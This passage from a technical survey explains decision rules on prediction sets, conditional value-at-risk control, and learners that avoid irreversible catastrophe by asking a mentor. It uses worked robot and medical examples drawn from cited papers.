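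These numbers give designers a reason to choose a smaller B. The guarantee then becomes informative much sooner, but it covers a loss that understates the worst harm.

### Harm outside the prediction set

The loss for a prediction set has a low cap because it only counts errors, not the harm they cause to the people affected by a decision. If α = 0.05, the true outcome may lie outside the set in 5% of cases, and the coverage guarantee doesn't limit the harm in those cases.

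One way to act on a prediction set is to consider the worst outcome inside it for each action, and to choose the action for which this worst loss is smallest. Kiyani and colleagues showed in 2025 that this rule is optimal for users who care only about how things go in a fraction 1 − α of cases. It ignores every outcome outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, offer a remedy for users who care about the expected loss. They imagine an opponent who may assign any probabilities to the outcomes, as long as the set receives at least 1 − α. If the worst outcome outside the set is worse than anything inside, the opponent does the most damage by giving it the remaining probability α. Each action therefore has the score

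score = worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The rule chooses the action with the lowest score.

The losses in the toy driving experiment illustrate the rule. A car can keep going, stop or swerve. The loss is 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping on a clear road, and 5 for an unnecessary swerve. Suppose the prediction set contains only "no obstacles" and α is 0.05.

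| Action | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside the set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 60 | 3 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Swerve | 5 | 65 | 8 |

The car keeps going. If the loss from a collision were 200, continuing would score 10 and the car would stop. A rule based only on what is in the set would keep the car going however large that loss was.

Wang and Dobriban combined this rule with prediction sets designed for the decision at hand, and tested the combination on chest X-rays. The program had to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. With the loss table that Kiyani and colleagues used, the new method had a slightly higher average loss than theirs but made fewer critical mistakes, where the program chooses the worst possible action for a sick patient. Wang and Dobriban then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. As α grew,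 the older method's average loss rose sharply, while the new method's stayed stable and its critical mistakes almost disappeared.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If the prediction set contains only "normal", taking no action scores 100 × α under the harsher table, and further tests score 6. The rule therefore selects further tests for every such patient once α exceeds 0.06. This avoids disasters, but it means testing many people who look healthy.

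In the driving experiment, which used real road images, the new method matched or beat all the alternatives on average loss. Given the same standard prediction sets, the new decision rule did better than the inside-only rule at α = 0.03 and above.

The theory behind the score assumes that the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α for each individual input. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that this is generally impossible to guarantee when inputs vary continuously. Their method guarantees it only on average over all inputs, and only for exchangeable data. If most of the misses happen in fog, the chance of a miss in fog is higher than the α used in the score, and the car will take too much risk there. The finite-sample guarantee also covers only how often the set contains the true outcome, not the resulting losses.

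The rule also needs a cap, because Wang and Dobriban assume that the largest losses are finite. The designer has to assign a finite loss to a collision, and whether the car stops depends on that number. If every available action could lead to unlimited loss outside the set, all the scores would be infinite and the rule could not choose between the actions.

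## Controlling the average of the worst losses

Even with an accurate cap, many mild rounds can outweigh a few terrible ones in an average. A common remedy in finance is to limit conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead. CVaR at level β is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of outcomes.

Suppose the delivery robot's losses over ten rounds are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The plain average is 0.1. At β = 0.8, the worst fifth is the last two losses, so CVaR is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. At β = 0.9 only the 0.6 counts, and at β = 0 CVaR equals the plain average. If the tail does not contain a whole number of losses, the smallest loss in it counts only in part. At β = 0.85 the tail holds one and a half losses, so CVaR is (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5, or about 0.47.

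Value-at-risk, an older measure, is the smallest value such that at least a fraction β of the losses are at or below it. In the example, it is 0.1 at β = 0.8. If the worst loss were 1 instead of 0.6, value-at-risk would still be 0.1, but CVaR would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

### A formula with an extra variable

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute CVaR without first working out where the tail begins:

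CVaR = the minimum over c of [ c + average of (loss − c)₊ / (1 − β) ]

Here (loss − c)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds c, or 0 if it does not. For the ten losses above and β = 0.8, different values of c give these results:

| c | Average of (loss − c)₊ | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

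The minimum is 0.4, as before. Raising c increases the first term and shrinks the second, and the second shrinks faster as long as more than a fraction 1 − β of the losses lie above c. Between 0 and 0.1, four of the ten losses lie above c, so raising c lowers the bracket. Above 0.2, only one does, so raising c no longer lowers it. The bracket is smallest when c is at the edge of the tail, where it equals c plus the tail's average excess over c, which is the average loss in the tail. Because CVaR is the minimum over c, a wrong c can overstate it but never understate it.

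The 1999 paper assumed for simplicity that losses vary continuously, which excludes a set of ten separate numbers. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to finite samples.

### Why a controller for averages is not enough

The proof for the conformal controller adds up losses, and each loss contributes the same amount to the total whatever happens in other rounds. CVaR counts only the worst losses, and whether a loss of 0.2 belongs to the worst fifth of a run depends on all the other losses, including later ones.

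For the same reason, two stretches of driving can each meet a CVaR target even though the combined stretch exceeds it. Suppose the ten rounds above are followed by ten rounds in a crowded market, each with a loss of 0.4. CVaR at β = 0.8 is 0.4 in each stretch, but over all twenty rounds it is 0.45, the average of the four worst losses (0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4). A controller that meets the target every day could therefore exceed it over the year.

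Statisticians describe this difficulty with the concept of elicitability. A quantity is elicitable if its true value minimizes the average of some scoring rule, as the mean minimizes average squared error. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) explains that CVaR is not elicitable because mixing two distributions with the same CVaR can produce a distribution with a different CVaR. However, *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, 2015) discusses the result that CVaR, also called expected shortfall, and value-at-risk are elicitable as a pair. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) finds a similar result for forecasts that must be right, on average, within many overlapping groups. CVaR can meet this standard together with quantiles, but not alone.

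In the formula, c is that second number. Once c is fixed, the expression in brackets is an ordinary average of a modified loss, c + (loss − c)₊/(1 − β), which we call the tail-weighted loss. A method that keeps the average of this loss at or below the target ε also keeps CVaR at or below ε.

### Methods that use data from before deployment

The first methods to apply this idea, or related ones, to machine-learning systems worked with a fixed set of past examples. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) sorts the losses on n independent examples. For each loss, it computes a lower limit on the share of future losses that will be no larger, and with high probability all these limits hold at once. They give an upper limit on every quantile of the loss, and averaging those upper limits over the tail gives an upper limit on CVaR. The method has to use the assumed largest loss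 for the part of the tail beyond the worst observed example.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on a program that lists the objects in a photograph. Their best bound guaranteed a CVaR of at most about 0.42, while the actual value was 0.21. For the average loss, the best bound was 0.055 and the actual value was 0.048. The CVaR guarantee is looser because only the worst examples provide much information about the tail. A bound based on an older inequality guaranteed a CVaR of at most 1.0, which is uninformative because 1.0 is the largest possible loss.

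Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, adapted conformal risk control, the calibration method described earlier, which targets an expected loss. They fix c, replace every loss with its tail-weighted version, and apply the original rule. This limits the CVaR of the next loss, provided the data are exchangeable and each loss moves in one direction as λ rises. The designer has to choose c from separate data, because choosing it from the calibration examples would invalidate the proof. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) removes the need for separate data by fixing a list of candidate values in advance and computing limits that hold for all of them at once with high probability. The designer can then use the calibration data to choose among them.

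Tail-weighting also raises the cap on the loss. With B = 1, β = 0.99 and c = 0, the largest tail-weighted loss is 100. For a target of 0.1, the rule of Yeh and colleagues needs at least 999 examples before it can select any setting other than the most cautious one, even if none of the examples had any loss. Controlling the expected loss at the same target would require at least nine examples.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied tail control to toxic output from language models. For each prompt, the model generates a set of candidate answers, and an automatic scorer discards those whose toxicity score reaches a cut-off λ. The loss is the worst human rating among the remaining answers, or 0 if none remain and the model declines to respond. Using a sample of rated prompts, the method picks the highest λ for which an upper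 confidence limit on CVaR stays within the target at λ and at every lower cut-off.

This works even if the scorer disagrees badly with people, but the system then has to generate more answers before one passes. The tests used a standard toxicity model in place of human raters and a deliberately biased version of it as the scorer. CVaR on new prompts stayed within the target at β = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The theorem holds only in the limit of many rated prompts, and only if the prompts after deployment come from the same distribution. The guarantee would no longer hold if users started asking for different things or if people campaigned to provoke toxic answers.

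### Learning the threshold while the system runs

The same four researchers then removed the assumption about the distribution in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Their controller adjusts λ and c together, and an adversary may choose each round's losses after seeing λ.

With losses and λ both scaled to run from 0 to 1, each round has four steps:

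1. The system acts with the current λ and observes the loss ℓ(t).
2. It computes the tail-weighted loss, s(t) = c(t) + (ℓ(t) − c(t))₊ / (1 − β).
3. The outer update changes λ by η · (ε − s(t)). This is the conformal controller's rule with s(t) in place of ℓ(t).
4. The inner update chooses the c that would have given the smallest total tail-weighted loss over all rounds so far, plus a penalty for moving away from 0.5.

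The penalty prevents large swings in c while there is little data. Its weight grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, more slowly than the total it is balanced against, so its effect on c shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm sets this weight from the losses so far, so the designer does not have to tune a second step size.

The table follows the robot for three rounds with β = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1.

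| Round | λ | c | Loss | Tail-weighted loss | Next λ | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.379 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.379 | 0 | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.264 | 0.6 | 1.943 | 0.248 | 0.600 |

The robot becomes more cautious after each of the first two rounds, although nothing went wrong in them, because the tail-weighted loss is never below c and c starts well above the target. As harmless rounds accumulate, c falls, and once it is below 0.1, harmless rounds will raise λ again. In round 3, the loss of 0.6 lowers λ by 0.184. The plain controller with the same target and step size would have lowered it by 0.05.

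### How regret connects the two updates

In online learning, regret is the total cost of a learner's changing choices minus the total cost of the best single choice in hindsight. Here the choices are the values of c and the cost is the tail-weighted loss. By the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, the best single c gives an average cost equal to the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred. After T rounds, therefore,

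average tail-weighted loss = realized CVaR + regret / T

The outer update keeps the left-hand side close to ε. If regret grows more slowly than T, the last term goes to zero and realized CVaR cannot stay above the target.

Large positive regret would make the controller too cautious. Large negative regret is possible because a moving c can do better than any fixed one, and it would be dangerous. If c matched the loss in every round, at 0 in quiet rounds and 1 in collisions, the tail-weighted loss would equal the plain loss, and the controller would limit only the average while the tail grew. Chen and colleagues therefore bound regret between −¼√q and ¾√q, where √q is at most √(T + 1) × β/(1 − β) for β of at least one half.

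The proof also has to show that λ cannot fall forever, which is harder than for the plain controller. Once λ is below its safest value, every loss is 0, but λ keeps falling as long as c is above ε. The proof starts from the last round in which λ was at or above that value. The regret bound converts the controller's total cost up to then into the cost of the best fixed c. A lemma limits how much a string of zero losses can increase this cost's excess over the target. The regret bound then converts the result back into the controller's own cost.

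Together, the two parts of the proof show that realized CVaR exceeds ε by at most a constant times 1/√T. The plain controller's excess shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

### What the theorem assumes

The losses must lie in a range that the designer knows in advance, because the algorithm needs both ends of the range to choose c. The theorem also assumes that below the lowest value of λ, the loss is the smallest in the range, whatever the adversary does.

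This second condition is stricter than "eventually safe", which limits only an average over K rounds. A language model can meet it by declining to answer, because an empty response has a toxicity of 0, but the delivery robot does not meet it even if it stands still. In one of the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the controller divides money between shares and Treasury bonds. That experiment does not strictly meet the condition either, because even the most cautious portfolio, which holds only bonds, can lose value.

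### How many rounds the theorem needs

For β of at least one half, the bounds that Chen and colleagues prove for the two updates combine to

realized CVaR ≤ ε + β/(1 − β) × (1 + 1/(4(1 − β))) × √(T + 1)/T + a remainder that shrinks as 1/T

The middle term dominates in long runs. For a largest possible loss of 1, the table gives the term's size after a million rounds and the number of rounds it takes to fall below 0.01.

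| β | Excess after a million rounds | Rounds until the excess is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.015 | 2.3 million |
| 0.90 | 0.032 | 9.9 million |
| 0.95 | 0.114 | 130 million |
| 0.99 | 2.57 | 66 billion |

At one decision per second, 2.3 million rounds would take about 80 eight-hour shifts, and 66 billion would take more than 6,000 years of daily shifts. At β = 0.99, the bound after a million rounds is above the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. The required number of rounds grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/(1 − β), so a tail one-tenth the size requires about ten thousand times as many rounds.

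These are worst-case guarantees, and realized CVaR settled near its target far sooner in the toxicity and investment experiments. Chen and colleagues also prove that every method of learning c has regret of at least about 0.4 × √(β/(1 − β)) × √T on some sequence of losses. At β = 0.99 this lower bound is about 4√T, compared with an upper bound of 74√T for their own algorithm. A different algorithm closes this gap when the designer knows T in advance and β is above one half.

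Most of the wait comes from learning c, not from limiting the tail. The first row of the earlier table, where c is 0, shows that CVaR is at most the average loss divided by 1 − β. An operator who wants a CVaR of at most 0.1 at β = 0.99 can therefore run the plain conformal controller with a target of 0.001. With η = 0.1, λ(1) = 0.5 and a setting λ_safe = 0 that is safe within one round, the theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues bounds the average loss by 0.001 + 6/T. CVaR is then at most 0.1 + 600/T, so any excess over 0.1 is below 0.01 after 60,000 rounds.

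This controller can be far too cautious. A robot with a loss of 0.1 in every round has a CVaR of exactly 0.1, but its average loss is a hundred times what the stricter rule allows. Chen and colleagues' method learns c, which can let such a robot keep operating. This makes the robot more useful, but the guarantee takes longer to hold.

### One catastrophe in a million rounds

Chen and colleagues motivate their work with systems in which a single catastrophic error can dominate the risk. How much such an error can raise realized CVaR depends on β and the length of the run, T. If one round's loss rises by 1 and c stays the same, the average in the formula rises by at most 1/((1 − β)T). Re-optimizing c can only make the increase smaller, so one catastrophe can raise realized CVaR by at most this amount.

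At β = 0.99 and a million rounds, the limit is 0.0001, because the tail consists of the worst 10,000 rounds and the catastrophe is one of them. That is a hundred times its weight in the plain average, but still far too little to show up against a target of 0.01. With no other losses, the robot could have 100 full collisions in those million rounds and still be on target.

One event can dominate the tail average only if the tail contains about one round, so β must be about 1 − 1/T, or 0.999999 for a million rounds. The excess in Chen and colleagues' theorem is then about 250 million, although no loss can exceed 1. The plain controller with a stricter target does not help either, because its excess of 6/((1 − β)T) becomes 6.

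No proof could establish the guarantee. When the tail is one round, realized CVaR is the largest loss of the whole run. A single loss of 1 sets it to 1, and later caution cannot lower it. A controller that learns from its losses would therefore have to avoid the first severe loss without having seen one.

Methods that use fixed data have a similar limit. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, point out that with n calibration examples, ordinary conformal prediction gives an infinitely wide interval whenever the allowed error rate is below 1/(n + 1). At such rates, fewer than one example is expected to lie in the tail. They therefore extrapolate by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model of how quickly large values become rare, to the largest forecasting errors in the calibration data. They use the fit to compute an upper confidence limit for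 errors larger than any yet seen.

Pasche and colleagues use this to forecast river flow a day ahead, where regulators may demand protection against floods rarer than any in the calibration data. The method's coverage depends on how good the confidence limit is, and on the tail continuing the pattern that appears in the largest observed errors. That continuation is plausible for a river, where rare floods are often larger versions of common ones. It is much less plausible for the delivery robot, because the distances at which the robot passes pedestrians contain little information about how often it will drive into a canal.

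### What a tail target improves

CVaR distinguishes rare severe losses from frequent small ones, even when their averages are equal. Suppose one robot has a loss of 0.01 in every round, and another has a full collision, with a loss of 1, in one round out of every 100 and otherwise no loss. Both have an average loss of 0.01. At β = 0.99, CVaR is 0.01 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

The second robot behaves like the one in the threshold cycle. If that robot's target of 0.01 applied to CVaR at β = 0.99 instead of the plain average, it could collide at most once per 10,000 rounds on average in the long run. The robot would still return close to danger, but a hundred times less often.

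The operator also cannot lower CVaR by improving rounds that were already mild. If the two losses of 0.1 in the first example fell to 0, the plain average would drop from 0.1 to 0.08, but CVaR at β = 0.8 would stay at 0.4. Adding quiet rounds can lower CVaR, however, because the tail is a fixed fraction of the whole run. If the robot spends ten more rounds on its charger without any loss, the worst fifth grows from two rounds to four, with losses of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and CVaR falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

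## When mistakes cannot be undone

Time on the charger can lower the robot's average loss and its CVaR, but it does not change the probability of completing a run without a catastrophe. This survival probability is 1 minus the total catastrophe probability, or the product of (1 − hazard) over all rounds. Rounds with no hazard leave the product unchanged and all others lower it, so no later round can raise it again.

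### Three kinds of hazard

The table compares a constant hazard with two that shrink as the robot gains experience.

| Hazard in round t | Average hazard over 1,000 rounds | Survival after 1,000 rounds | Survival after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.0065 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.00064 | 50% | 50% |

If the robot's hazard in round t is 1/(t + 1), its chances of surviving each successive round are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1/(T + 1) that it survives all of the first T rounds. The hazard falls every round and its average tends to zero, so the average eventually drops below any positive target an operator might set. But the survival probability also tends to zero, so the robot is almost surely destroyed if it runs long enough.

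With a hazard of 1/(t + 1)², the product is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never falls below one half. The results differ because the sum of the hazards 1/(t + 1) grows without bound, reaching 6.5 after a thousand rounds and 13.4 after a million, while the sum for 1/(t + 1)² never exceeds 0.645.

In general, the survival probability is at least 1 minus the sum of the hazards and at most e^(−sum). An endless run therefore has a positive chance of survival only if the sum stays bounded. Keeping the total probability of catastrophe at or below 0.001 requires a sum of about 0.001 or less. A target for the average lets the sum grow in proportion to T. Even a target of zero would not be enough for the conformal controller, because its theorem would still allow the delivery robot a total loss of 10.

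*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) applies the same product to robots that nobody resets after a failure, and concludes that they inevitably end in an irreversible state whenever the hazards cannot be completely avoided. This is true if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, but not in general. A hazard of 1/(t + 1)² never reaches zero, yet half of all runs survive. Survival depends on how fast a learner can reduce its hazard, and whether it can do so without causing the harm it is learning about.

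### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a delivery robot on a quay can take one of two ramps. One leads up to the street, where the robot can work for years, and the other leads into the canal, where it sinks. The ramps look the same, and the robot has never used either. If its rule picks the left ramp with probability p, it sinks with probability p when the left ramp leads into the canal, and with probability 1 − p when the right one does. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so any rule for choosing a ramp has at least a one-half chance of sinking the robot in one of the two layouts. The robot would be safe if it stayed on the quay, but it would deliver no parcels.

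Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to high reward forever or low reward forever, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar pair of environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 in every round, and action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Every algorithm does badly in at least one of them, however long it runs.

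Most of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs assume that the environment resets after each episode, and others assume that every state can be reached from every other. A less obvious approach is to compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current position. Under this measure, a robot stuck at the bottom of a canal counts as successful, because no other robot could do better from there.

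*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent whose behaviour becomes optimal, in this last, forgiving sense, in every environment that a computer could simulate. It shows that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. "Incapacitated" means that, from some point on, the agent has no recognizable opportunity left to destroy itself, which for a capable machine would be a severe loss of ability.

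The proof rests on a lemma that the agent must try everything infinitely often. If it stopped trying some course of action, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt brings maximal reward forever, and no finite record can rule this out. But if a course of action has at least a 0.001 probability of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's probability of surviving infinitely many attempts is zero. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, an idea he never tested.

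### Asking a mentor

A learner that cannot safely learn by trial and error can still ask someone who knows what to do. Plaut and colleagues develop a theory of such learners in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who follows a fixed policy that need not be optimal. If the learner asks, it sees what the mentor would do with that input and does the same.

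Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the survival probability, whether or not the rounds are independent. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the planned length T of the run grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

The learner never observes a payoff. Plaut and colleagues argue that in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, and perhaps some close calls, but not how probable it was. The conformal controller, by contrast, depends entirely on seeing a loss after each round. An advantage of not observing payoffs is that the learner's behaviour cannot depend on them, so one guarantee simultaneously covers every payoff function that meets the theory's assumptions.

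The main assumption is "local generalization", which lets the learner transfer what it has seen to similar situations. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that some constant L exists such that, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

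If L is 0.5 and the two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most 0.005 to the hazard. The learner does not need to know L.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, regret approaches 1 in the worst case, where the learner almost certainly does not survive even though the mentor certainly would.

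The construction draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has no hazard at the edges of the section, but its hazard rises towards the middle as steeply as L permits. The safe action is chosen separately for each section, so asking about one section doesn't help the learner with the others, and it can only guess in sections it hasn't asked about.

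Suppose L is 1, the run has 100 million rounds, and the learner asks 10,000 questions. An adversary divides the range into a million sections, so the questions cover at most 1% of them. In the other 99 million rounds, the learner guesses wrong about half the time, or about 49.5 million times. Each wrong guess has a hazard of at most one in two million, and one in four million on average. The hazards add up to about 12.4, so the survival probability is about four in a million.

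The average hazard in this run is about one in eight million, so a long-run average would look excellent. The result would hold even if the learner knew L and every future input in advance.

The adversary needs more sections than the learner has questions, since otherwise the learner could ask about all of them. But there must also be fewer sections than rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each would be so narrow that even a wrong guess in every round would leave a survival probability of about e^(−1/2), or 61%. The proof works because the adversary can always choose a suitable number between the two when questions grow more slowly than rounds.

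### An algorithm that asks in unfamiliar situations

The construction relies on a mentor whose policy becomes more complex as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, which they measure in one of two standard ways. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "stop if someone is closer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each situation based on the previous answers.

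A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs, but even the simple distance rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension when c can take any value in a range. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning they are random enough that an adversary cannot concentrate them on a few chosen points. It is not known whether a finite VC dimension is also enough when the inputs are fully adversarial.

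The algorithm first builds a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight. Each round then has three steps:

1. With a small probability, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer. It then provisionally selects a candidate that fits the answer best.
2. In all other rounds, it draws a candidate at random, with heavier candidates more likely.
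3. It looks for a stored example in which the mentor took the action that this candidate proposes. If none lies within a distance r of the present input, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how often the learner differs from the mentor, and the check on distance limits how much each difference can add to the hazard. For inputs with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−2/(2n+1)). Ignoring logarithms and constants, the learner then makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes in the whole run, and each adds at most L × T^(−2/(2n+1)) to the hazard. Together they add at most about L × T^(−1/(2n+1)). This total shrinks in longer runs because the limit on each mistake's added hazard falls faster than the number of mistakes grows.

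The total grows during any one run, since every round can only add to it. But the final total is smaller when the designer plans a longer run, because the algorithm then uses a smaller r from the start and is more cautious throughout.

The designer therefore has to know T beforehand. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that a standard "doubling trick" removes this requirement for a closely related algorithm. Whenever the planned time runs out, the trick restarts the algorithm with twice the planned length. This works well for averages, but the catastrophe bounds of the phases add up. The first and shortest phase contributes the most, so the total does not approach zero unless that phase is very long.

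### How slowly the bound improves

The theorem gives a regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T and a number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T. The table omits the logarithms and sets all constants to 1, so it shows only the scale.

| Input dimensions (n) | Regret shrinks as | Increase in rounds that halves it | Share of rounds with a question, at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | 8 times | 10% |
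| 2 | T^(−1/5) | 32 times | 25% |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | about 2.1 million times | 72% |

With 10 dimensions, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2²¹, or about two million, times as many rounds. With the logarithm included, T^(−1/21) × log T rises until T reaches e²¹, about 1.3 billion rounds, then falls. At one decision per second, reaching that point would take about 125 years of daily eight-hour shifts.

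The mentor also has to answer questions often. In 10 dimensions, the learner would ask about 720,000 questions in a million rounds, and even over a trillion rounds it would ask in about half of them. This is because the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, and the learner has to ask at least once in nearly every region it visits.

These are worst-case bounds, and a mentor on real streets may be much easier to learn from. Plaut and colleagues also suggest starting with recorded examples, so that the mentor's answers would not have to cover the whole input space. But a robot that works from camera images has far more than 10 input dimensions unless somebody finds a compact description of what matters in the images. For such a robot, the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but gives no useful bound for its first years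 of operation.

### From staying safe to being useful

A robot can avoid catastrophe by never leaving its depot, but then it learns nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the theory to learners that must also perform their task, in environments where actions affect future states and nobody resets the system.

The comparison also changes. The learner and the mentor start in the same state and run separately for T rounds, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1, because Hell is an absorbing state and the learner misses out on reward for the rest of the run.

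The proof uses three reductions to turn an ordinary learning algorithm, which receives the correct answer after every round, into one for irreversible environments. The first reduction adapts the algorithm to receive only a random sample of the answers. If it receives k answers in T rounds, its error bound becomes T/k times the original bound for a run of k rounds.

The second reduction adds the familiarity check, in which the learner asks the mentor for help whenever the current state is too far from every stored example with the same action. This turns a limit on the number of errors into a limit on the total probability of catastrophe relative to the mentor's.

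The third reduction does not change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its reward regret is at most T + 1 times its catastrophe regret. The proof splits reward regret into regret from reaching worse states than the mentor and regret from choosing worse actions in the states the learner reaches. Because the learner never sees payoffs, its guarantee also covers payoffs that describe the chance of moving from good states to bad ones. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment would not be enough to guarantee high reward, since the depot-bound robot also does that.

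The final bounds on the reward regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again with a logarithmic factor in the regret bound. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round and the share of rounds with a question tend to zero. In 10 dimensions, halving either takes about four million times as many rounds. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of candidate policies also takes a lot of computation.

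### Advisers in Bayesian methods

Earlier researchers let a learner ask for help but relied on Bayesian beliefs instead of distances. Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and, for several rounds, aims for the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It discards any hypothesis whose probability becomes very small. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the adviser decide.

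The check works because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, a state that permanently destroys value, so any action the adviser might take is safe. Kosoy also assumes that the adviser takes the best action with at least some small probability. This lets the learner approach the best possible performance even if the adviser rarely achieves it, whereas the learner of Plaut and colleagues aims only to match its mentor.

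The regret bound grows as H^(3/4) and the bound on delegations as H^(1/4), where H is the horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that the learner cares about. For a horizon of a million rounds, that suggests about 32 delegations, far fewer than the bounds based on distance, but this estimate ignores constant factors. Both bounds assume that the list of hypotheses contains the true one, and both grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so a list of 100 multiplies them by at least 1,000. Even if every other constant were 1, the horizon would have to exceed a trillion rounds before the regret bound became informative.

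Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many world-models instead of the finite list. Their agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It asks its mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every available policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

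In the limit, this agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. It also has a safety guarantee for its whole lifetime. For any given event that has never happened, such as the robot falling into the canal, with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause it, and only the mentor might be.

The proof pairs the true world-model with a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, no observation can tell the two apart, so the twin keeps the same probability relative to the true model. If the share of belief over which the agent considers the worst case is large enough to include the twin, the worst case for causing the event is zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks. The designer does not have to describe the event, or even think of it.

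The chance that this fails is at most

(1 − share of belief considered) / (initial probability of the twin)

If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, an operator who wants a failure chance of at most 0.001 must have the agent consider models that make up all but a billionth of its belief. Such an agent would reject a lot, because unprecedented good events have twins too. The method is also intractable except for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter do not say how fast performance improves, and they note that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments.

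A prior can also be badly wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this with agents that choose among several options in a world that may be safe or risky. In a risky world, the most attractive option sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. Ordinary Bayesian agents that start out nearly certain the world is safe keep choosing that option. An "infra-Bayesian" agent, which does not assign a single probability to the world being risky, avoids that option but earns much less than the others when the world is fairly safe.

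### Safe eventually or safe throughout

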